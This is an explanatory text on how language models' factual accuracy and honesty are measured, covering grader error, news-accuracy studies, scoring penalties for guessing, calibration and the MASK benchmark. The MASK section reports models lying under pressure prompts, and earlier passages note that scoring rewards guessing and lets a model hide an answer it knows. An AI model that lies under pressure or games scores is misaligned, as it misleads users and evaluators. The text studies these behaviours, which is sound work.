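Splitting can also change a sentence's meaning. If we had dropped the word "official", the last claim would have been that poverty rose in 2020. The Census Bureau also publishes a supplemental poverty measure, which fell that year to 9.1%, so this claim would have been doubtful at best.

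The two measures moved in opposite directions largely because the supplemental one counts the stimulus payments as income and the official one doesn't. Someone who reads that the government sent the payments and that the rate still rose will probably conclude that the payments failed to reduce poverty. Both claims are true but the conclusion is wrong, much as in Williams's story of the opened mail. Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee described a related problem with FActScore in 2024. A model can combine true facts about several people with the same name into a biography of someone who never existed, and every fact in it will pass.

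Later methods deal with some of these problems. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, so opinions and advice don't count as failures. Wang and colleagues describe two others, HalluMeasure and CLATTER. HalluMeasure also splits an answer into claims, but has a model reason step by step about each one. CLATTER looks for the part of the source text that bears on each claim, checks whether that part implies the claim, and then combines the results. These methods should make verdicts on single claims more accurate, but they don't address what a reader will infer from several claims together.

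A score that counts only the share of true claims also rewards a model for padding its answer with obvious truths or for saying very little. SAFE is therefore combined with a measure that gives credit for the number of supported claims, up to a chosen limit. The FACTS suite grades whole answers instead. For its questions about images, people listed the essential facts, and an answer has to cover them without contradicting anything else that is known. One model described a mural correctly except for saying that the artist's name was in white letters when it was in black, and the grader marked this as a contradiction.

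### How often the grader is wrong

A language model does most of the grading in these tests. When the reference answer is short, the grader mainly compares two pieces of text and rarely makes mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. Haas and colleagues looked for difficult cases by having the grader mark each answer ten times and reading the answers whose grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, and replies that questioned whether the requested information existed. A small random check like Wei and colleagues' could easily miss such cases.

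Checking long answers is much harder. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Its designers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, so the human verdicts weren't a perfect standard either.

FACTS Grounding, the FACTS suite's test with supplied documents, uses two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. People had judged that the document supported 252 of the answers and not the other 68. We can calculate from the reported precision and recall that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 210 of the supported answers and 35 of the unsupported ones, while GPT-5 passed 183 and 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human raters on 76% of the answers and GPT-5 on 72%, but a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 79%. This is why Cheng and colleagues chose the graders by a measure that gives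 the supported and unsupported groups equal weight.

These errors can cancel out in the total. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 245 of the 320 answers, or 77%, which is close to the true 79%, although about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. The agreement wouldn't last if the answers got worse. If a fraction *t* of a model's answers are good and the grader makes the same kinds of error at the same rates, the share it passes is

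0.83*t* + 0.51(1 − *t*).

For a model with only 60% good answers, the formula gives about 71%. A 19-point gap between two models would shrink to 6 points in their scores. One could correct for this by solving the equation for *t*, but the estimate that the grader passes 51% of bad answers comes from only 68 cases, and the rate may differ for another model's answers. The formula also doesn't apply directly to the published score, which averages the two graders and then fails answers that don't address the request.

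A model used as a grader may also favour its own output. Cheng and colleagues mention evidence of this, which is why they use graders from two companies for the document test. For FACTS Parametric they use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also one of the models being scored and comes second. They compared its scores with those of a panel that included o3 and Grok 4, and the models came out in the same order. This is good evidence against favouritism, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that all three graders had learned from the same text. A correct reference answer protects against such mistakes because the grader relies less on what it has learned.

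### Documents and search engines

When a model answers from a document, we can check its answer against the document or against the world. FACTS Grounding instructs the model to use only the document, which may be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the graders judge only whether the document supports the answer. If the document gives the wrong poverty rate, a model that repeats it passes and one that corrects it fails. The score therefore measures how reliably the model reports what the document says. To measure how reliable its answers are about the world, we would also have to check the documents.

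A model can do well on this test by saying almost nothing. In one example, a model asked for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy answered that it was renewable and clean but had some challenges too. The document supports that answer, but the graders also decide whether an answer addresses the request, and answers like this one don't count as accurate.

Search raises a similar problem, because the model depends on the pages it finds. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences in their scores don't come from using different engines. But each score still reflects the model together with Brave and the web at the time. Claude 4.5 Opus got 73% right on this test and 31% on the memory test. The questions differ, so we can't attribute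 the whole gap to search, but the model's score from memory would be a poor guide to its score with search.

Evaluators can tell whether the model or its sources caused an error only if they keep the pages it used. When Microsoft's Copilot told a BBC journalist that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, its source was a BBC article from 2006, which may have been right when it appeared. When Google's Gemini said that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items", its answer did not match the White House page it cited. Both answers were false and count against the assistants, but better search results would have prevented only the first.

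### Questions about the news

These examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest recent study of ordinary use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

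The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and significant problems of accuracy in 20%. People often quote the 45% figure, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still reporting it in July 2026, but it isn't the share of answers that were false. The most common problem, according to the EBU, was sourcing, in 31% of answers. This included claims with no source and claims that the cited source didn't support. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of theirs. The 14% of answers with missing context include some misleading answers that checking single claims would miss.

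The 2,709 answers were to only 30 questions. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, so a different mix of questions could have given a very different average. The journalists also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The broadcasters compete with the assistants for their audience, so it would be good to have other people grade some of the same answers.

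The BBC had done a smaller study six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's own answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop in accuracy problems could be due to chance. The products also differed, since the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

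Several studies have followed. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar results from a Polish replication. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Daily testing can catch answers that change when the facts haven't, which a single round can't. Full Fact found many accurate answers, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive political topics. But some models presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

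The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of their answers about elections had at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. These figures can't be compared directly with the EBU's 20%, which covers only significant errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, which experts helped build. Without knowing how often that model is wrong, it is hard to say how much of the 36% comes from chatbot errors rather than grading errors.

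The table lists the main designs and the best result on each benchmark. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

| Test | Size | What the grader checks against | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 questions | Short reference answer | GPT-4.1 | 55% right (Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025) |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 questions | Short reference answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% right (Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
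| FACTS Search | 1,884 questions | Short reference answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% right (Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
| FACTS Grounding | Documents of up to 32,000 tokens | The supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 74% passed (Gemini 2.5 Pro, December 2025) |
| FACTS Multimodal | 1,522 questions about images | List of facts written by people | A language model | 47% passed (Gemini 2.5 Pro, December 2025) |
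| EBU and BBC study | 30 questions, 2,709 answers | Journalists' knowledge and the cited sources | Journalists | 20% with significant accuracy problems (four assistants, mid-2025) |

### Grading without knowing what the model believes

In late May 2025, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that the current Pope was Francis and, in the same answer, that Francis had died on 21 April. It is hard to say what Copilot believed, if anything, but the journalist who graded the answer didn't need to know. Leo XIV was Pope, so the first claim was false. All the tests above likewise give a lie the same mark as a sincere mistake.

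Wei and colleagues describe SimpleQA as a test of whether models "know what they know". Its graders mark "I don't know" as "not attempted" rather than wrong because the reply contains no answer, and they don't check whether the model had one. But "I don't know" is also a statement about the model itself, and it would be false if the model did know. To count it among the model's false statements, we would need to find out what the model believes. SimpleQA avoids this, so a model that hides an answer it knows gets the same mark as one that has no answer.

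## Choosing a score for reliability

After graders have marked each answer right, wrong or not attempted, someone has to turn the marks into a score. Suppose a bold model answers all 1,000 questions on a test and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. A cautious model gets 450 right and 50 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 500.

| Score | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 45% |
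| Right answers out of answers given | 60% | 90% |
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 200 | 400 |
| +1 if right, −9 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | −3,000 | 0 |

The bold model scores better on accuracy and worse on every other measure, yet the two models may have the same knowledge. Suppose the bold model also got 450 right and 50 wrong on the questions that the cautious model answered. Its other 500 answers were guesses, of which 150 were right and 350 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the guesses add 150 − 350*k* points, which is a gain only if *k* is below about 0.43. Choosing a score therefore means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

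An evaluator can postpone this decision by reporting both coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The bold model has 100% coverage and 40% risk, and the cautious one has 50% coverage and 10% risk. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats low coverage as a failure only after taking the accompanying risk into account. But people who rank or train models usually want one number.

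### Penalties for wrong answers

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards guessing. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a wild guess is worth making. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and one could give some credit for "I don't know".

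OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also explains why models have so much to guess about. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates on three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining, the paper points out, but the usual scoring doesn't reward it for doing so.

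Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a threshold of zero, we are back to ordinary scoring.

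Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) want the threshold in the instructions because no model can do best under every hidden penalty unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, a single model could do best at all thresholds by abstaining more when the penalty is higher. In the version of their paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They would rather convert the main benchmarks than add more hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards.

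It is unclear how much benchmarks contribute to the problem, since developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise errors whatever the leaderboards do. The argument doesn't show how strongly developers respond to the incentive that benchmarks create. There is better evidence that training rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" during training and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

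The threshold rule also assumes that a model can judge how likely it is to be right and act on that judgement, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge existing models may not be able to do. A low score could mean that the model can answer few of the questions correctly, that it misjudges how likely its answers are to be right, or that it ignores the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A date that is a day off counts the same as one that is a century off, and a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" has no obvious category.

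In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) object that scores for correctness ignore consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded may spread a particular falsehood, while one whose answer changes with the wording is more like someone guessing. They found inconsistency of over 50% on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT. We can distinguish these two kinds of error by repeating the questions in different words, but not by penalizing wrong answers.

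Some testers deliberately hide the penalty for wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%, but the products are given only the question. This tests how a product behaves in ordinary use, whereas stating the penalty tests whether a model can adjust to it. *I-CALM* (2026) states its payoffs in the prompt, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is 2*p* − 1, so it should answer only if this is more than 0.4. The credit for abstaining therefore raises the threshold for answering from 50% to 70%.

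### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built its factual test around a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and a model that answers "25" instead of "24.8" is only partly right. Models answer from memory, as in the main results for SimpleQA Verified.

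If a model gets *c* questions right, *p* partly right and *i* wrong, and abstains on *a*, its score on the Omniscience Index is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Our bold model would score 20 and the cautious one 40. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. But with a penalty of 1 point, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would lose points by following the instructions.

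At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 got about 49% of all questions wrong, for an index score of roughly −10, and Grok 4 got about 39% wrong, for a score of roughly 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% right and about 31% wrong. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out, though no model came close to doing this.

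The index can also rise because a model knows more, even if it guesses just as freely. Soon after the launch, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's, which makes it about 53%, so it must have been wrong on about 40% of the questions. It ranked above Claude 4.1 Opus despite giving more wrong answers.

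Jackson and colleagues therefore also report a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right. This figure can mislead too. Suppose two models each give 100 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. One gets 800 right and abstains on 100, so its hallucination rate is 50%. The other gets 100 right and abstains on 800, so its rate is 11%. Yet when they answer, the model with the higher hallucination rate is right 89% of the time and the other only 50%.

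In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the new name for the index), 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

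Carbon and Fable 5.1 are a real example of the cautious model and the bold model. We can calculate from the published figures that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 scores higher if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but Carbon scores higher if each wrong answer deducts more than about half a point. Contamination probably explains little of this difference, because across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

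Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index. At least one general ranking of models therefore includes a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

### How much a "yes" should change one's mind

A model's accuracy at judging whether claims are true depends on the share of them that are true, so it may not carry over to another set of claims. Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If half the claims are true, it is right 80% of the time. If only 10% are true, it is right 72% of the time, while a model that always said "no" would be right 90% of the time.

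The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. It is the probability of a "yes" when the claim is true divided by the probability of a "yes" when it is false, here 0.9/0.3 = 3. To use it, we express our initial probability as odds and multiply by the ratio:

odds after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If we thought the claim was 50% likely to be true, the odds were 1 to 1, and a "yes" raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If we thought it was 10% likely, the odds were 1 to 9, and a "yes" raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. To check the second result by counting, suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are true. The model outputs "yes" for 90 of the true claims and 270 of the false ones, so a quarter of its "yes" answers are right.

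The ratio for a "no" is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. A "no" lowers a probability of 50% to 12.5%, so this model's "no" is stronger evidence than its "yes". An answer with a ratio of 1 carries no information. If the ratio for "yes" is below 1, a "yes" counts against the claim, as it would coming from a known habitual liar.

As with Laplace's two witnesses, we can multiply the ratios of two sources only if their errors are independent, so hearing "yes" twice from the same model doesn't give a ratio of 9. Large ratios are also hard to estimate. If a model affirms 90 of 100 true claims and 1 of 100 false ones, its ratio is 90, but one more mistake on the false claims would halve it.

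### Discrimination and bias

A model that says "yes" to 30% of false claims may be poor at telling true from false, or it may just say "yes" too readily. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence that the claim is true, and that the model says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a threshold. True claims tend to produce more evidence than false ones, but the two distributions overlap.

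The sensitivity, *d′*, measures discrimination, as the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. If *H* is the share of true claims that get a "yes" and *F* is the share of false ones that do, then

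*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For our model, *z*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *z*(0.3) is about −0.52. This gives a *d′* of about 1.81 and a *c* of about −0.38. A negative *c* means that the model leans towards "yes".

If we moved the threshold and left everything else alone, *d′* would stay the same but the answers would change.

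| Criterion (*c*) | "Yes" to true claims | "Yes" to false claims | Ratio for "yes" | 50% becomes, after "yes" | 50% becomes, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.38 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 4.5 | 82% | 18% |
| +0.38 | 70% | 10% | 7 | 87.5% | 25% |

If a model rarely says "yes", its "yes" is stronger evidence that a claim is true, but its "no" is weaker evidence that a claim is false. Someone screening for possible errors might prefer the top row, because few true claims would get a "no". Someone who publishes whatever the model approves might prefer the bottom row.

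A source that leans towards "yes" can be sincere. It may need little evidence before it believes a claim, and then say exactly what it believes. This can be reasonable, for example if most claims of that kind are true. An insincere source that says "yes" to please its user when it believes the answer is no may produce the same 90% and 30%, and so the same *c*.

A model's criterion can also change with the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments in which models classified texts under prompts meant to change their response bias. The prompts mostly moved the criterion and left sensitivity about the same, as the theory requires. When the prompt stated how common each class was, models with only pretraining adjusted too little. Among those with further training, two adjusted too much and one too little, and the size of the adjustment depended on the wording.

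Forced choice measures discrimination without asking for a "yes". *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gave models 2,000 trivia questions, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones, and converted the share of right choices into *d′*. A readiness to say "yes" can't help a model, because it has to reject three options on every question. It might still favour an option for its position, such as the one listed first.

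Computing *d′* from just two rates assumes that both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, which can't be tested using those rates alone. The formula also gives no finite value if a model says "yes" to every true claim or to no false ones, since *z* is then infinite.

### Stated confidence

Models can output a confidence level along with each answer. Kalai and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 definition of calibration, which requires that it rain on about the same share of days as the chance of rain a weather forecaster gave for those days. Suppose the bold model attaches one of two confidence levels to each of its 1,000 answers.

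| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 60% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The model is overconfident by 10 points at the higher level and 20 at the lower. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level, is 15 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

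The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes each answer separately. It squares the difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averages the squares, so lower is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average here is 0.225. We can split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

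- The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right, or 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025.
- Resolution is how far the shares right at each level differ from the overall share, or 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04.
- Uncertainty depends only on the overall share right, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The sum is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. (Meteorologists often call the calibration part "reliability", a much narrower sense of the word.)

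A model that reported 60% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, but it would have no resolution either. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident model's. Perfect calibration may therefore be little help to someone deciding which answers to trust. Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. A user who knew the table could read the overconfident model's "90%" as 80% and its "60%" as 40%. This would lower its Brier score to 0.20 without changing the model, but relabelling cannot add resolution.

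Under the Brier score, a model also can't improve its expected score by stating a confidence other than its real one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *r*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *r* = *p*. The scorer can reward accurate reports of confidence without knowing the model's real confidence, or whether it has degrees of belief at all.

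### Verbal confidence and token probabilities

Two common ways to get a confidence figure from a model are to ask it how sure it is, which gives its verbal confidence, and to look up the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model with rewards.

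Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's verbal confidence better predicts the correctness of its answer or its decision to commit to it. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. In the second stage, it saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and tell the user "I don't know".

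He measured this with the AUROC, which for correctness is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the confidence levels in the table above would score about 0.71. In four models that don't reason at length before answering, token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, and verbal confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. Across all eight models, verbal confidence predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

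This gap could arise even if verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model commits whenever that estimate is high enough, verbal confidence would predict the decision almost perfectly and correctness less well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. Only noise should have remained if the explanation were right. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

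He also trained probes on activations from one of these models, Gemma 4, recorded just after it answered and before it saw the second-stage prompt. A probe predicting the later decision reached an AUROC of about 0.94, and one predicting correctness reached 0.66. When he shifted the activations in a direction associated with verbal confidence, how often the model abstained changed. He concludes that verbal confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

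The test with the remainder works only if token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer. This is doubtful for models that reason at length, because their uncertainty may be spread over the whole chain of reasoning. In those models, verbal confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven comparisons. The decisions to commit also weren't arbitrary, since models abstained more often when their answer was wrong, by 3 to 26 percentage points, in every combination of model and question set in the main experiments.

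Results can also change during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured several kinds of confidence in the same dialogues. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one more message from the user lowered the calibration error of verbal confidence but raised the error of the answer's token probabilities. It made no difference to a third measure, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. Papers that report "calibration" from different measures may therefore not be comparable.

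Tran's results also show that an option to abstain can suppress correct answers. When Qwen2.5-7B could abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had twice got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had twice got right. It was only about 1.5 times as likely to abstain on the questions it had got wrong, so an abstention was weak evidence that it would have answered incorrectly.

### Matching the score to the use

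To compare how much two models know, it makes sense to have both answer every question and to score them by plain accuracy. Otherwise, a difference in caution will look like a difference in knowledge. Plain accuracy also suits someone who wants suggestions and will check each one, since a wrong suggestion does them little harm.

If someone will act on the answers without checking them, the penalty for a wrong answer should match the harm it does. If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the penalty should be 9. At that penalty, the cautious model from the start of this section is no better than having no model, and the bold model is much worse than having none. Abstaining may need a penalty too. A helpline that passes unanswered questions to a nurse can score "I don't know" below zero to account for her time, which lowers the confidence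 at which the model should answer.

For fact-checkers, it is more useful to know how often the model says "yes" to true claims and how often it says "yes" to false ones, because they can combine these two rates with their own estimate of what share of the claims they see are true. But the rates have to come from claims like the ones they check.

The right score for stated confidence depends on who will use that confidence. Engineers who send the least certain answers to a human reviewer need high resolution or a high AUROC, and can correct the calibration themselves. A member of the public who reads "90% sure" will probably take it at face value, so calibration matters more for them.

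If testers publish how many questions a model got right, got wrong and left unanswered, readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers. To score stated confidence, readers need those counts at each confidence level. An index of 20 alone doesn't show whether a model got 600 questions right and 400 wrong, or got 200 right and left the other 800 unanswered.

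## Measuring sincerity separately

A test of sincerity needs evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the statement being tested. Some researchers ask the model the same question again when it has no obvious reason to lie. Others examine the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a sentence.

### How the MASK benchmark works

Ren and colleagues took the first approach in the MASK benchmark, the source of the example about the poverty rate. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a single question, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, or what the rate was.

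The tester begins with a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false. Some of these prompts ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods or to make up statistics. Others give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. The prompts avoid obvious fiction, because a model that says the Moon is made of cheese in a game isn't deceiving anyone. They also avoid phrases like "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to hide that belief.

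Next, the tester removes the pressure and asks the model the direct question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester also asks two related questions, whose answers should be consistent with the first. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives the example of asking whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. A related question might be whether the species is extinct. If the model's answers vary or are inconsistent with each other, the tester treats it as having no belief on the matter. If the pressure prompt supplied the facts, the tester skips these questions and assumes the model believes what it read.

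A second language model then identifies how each reply completes the proposition. Reporting what "some people say" doesn't complete it, but stating what "all scientific evidence indicates" does. Finally, an ordinary program compares the pressured answer with the belief. The answer is a lie if they differ and honest if they match. Cases where the tested model evaded the question or had no belief go into a separate group.

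Ren and colleagues checked the automatic grading by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o about its pressured answers in a follow-up meant to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials of lying agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This check is weaker because it assumes GPT-4o was sincere about whether it had lied.

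### What the scores show

In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. These rates don't estimate how often the models lied in ordinary use, because the examples deliberately put them under pressure. According to Scale Labs, the writers also tested their prompts on seven models to find out which prompts worked. As with SimpleQA, this selection made the test harder than everyday questions.

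A model's honesty score on MASK is the share of examples on which it didn't lie, so evading the question and having no belief both raise the score. The smallest Llama model tested, with about a billion parameters, stated its belief under pressure on 13.9% of the examples, lied on 13.1%, and was evasive or had no belief to contradict on the other 73%. Its honesty score was therefore 86.9%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%.

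This affects the benchmark's best-known result. Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between training compute and each of the two scores for 27 models. (A rank correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.) The correlation was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models with more training compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The negative correlation is partly due to small models having fewer beliefs. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs, they found no correlation. The evidence that size made models less honest is therefore weaker than the evidence that larger models weren't more honest.

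GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples in a single run, but it lied at least once in ten runs on 63% of them. The second figure is the better measure of whether persistent retrying can push a model into lying.

The scores from early 2025 are out of date. In October 2026, the highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, was 96.28%. Four models tied for first place because their scores were within the margin of error. One was Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, at 95.33%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored 72.27%. Scale Labs also reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models. If this holds for the leaders too, they state their beliefs under pressure on only about 60% to 70% of the examples, rarely contradict them, and otherwise evade the question or have no belief to state.

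### The missing third figure

MASK's accuracy score compares beliefs with facts, so neither it nor the honesty score measures the share of statements made under pressure that were true. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no items under pressure. It has true beliefs about 80 of them but denies 20 of those beliefs. It has false beliefs about the other 20 and states them all.

| | States its belief | Denies its belief | Total |
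|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 60 true statements | 20 false statements | 80 |
| False belief | 20 false statements | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model's beliefs are accurate 80% of the time and it is honest 80% of the time, but only 60% of its statements are true. If its errors and lies were independent, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its statements would be true. The actual figure is lower because the model lies only when its belief is true.

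The same two scores are compatible with many other results. If the model had stated all its true beliefs and denied all 20 false ones, every statement would have been true. If *x* of the 20 denials are of true beliefs, the number of true statements is 100 − 2*x*, which can range from 60 to 100.

We should expect a figure close to the low end on MASK, because its prompts push models towards falsehoods. If a model already believes the falsehood that a press release calls for, it can write the release sincerely, so only models with the true belief have to lie. Multiplying the two published scores together, or applying the formula, would therefore tend to overestimate how often the pressured statements are true. One can calculate the third figure directly from the benchmark's records, which include both the pressured answer and the correct one.

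### What counts as evidence of belief

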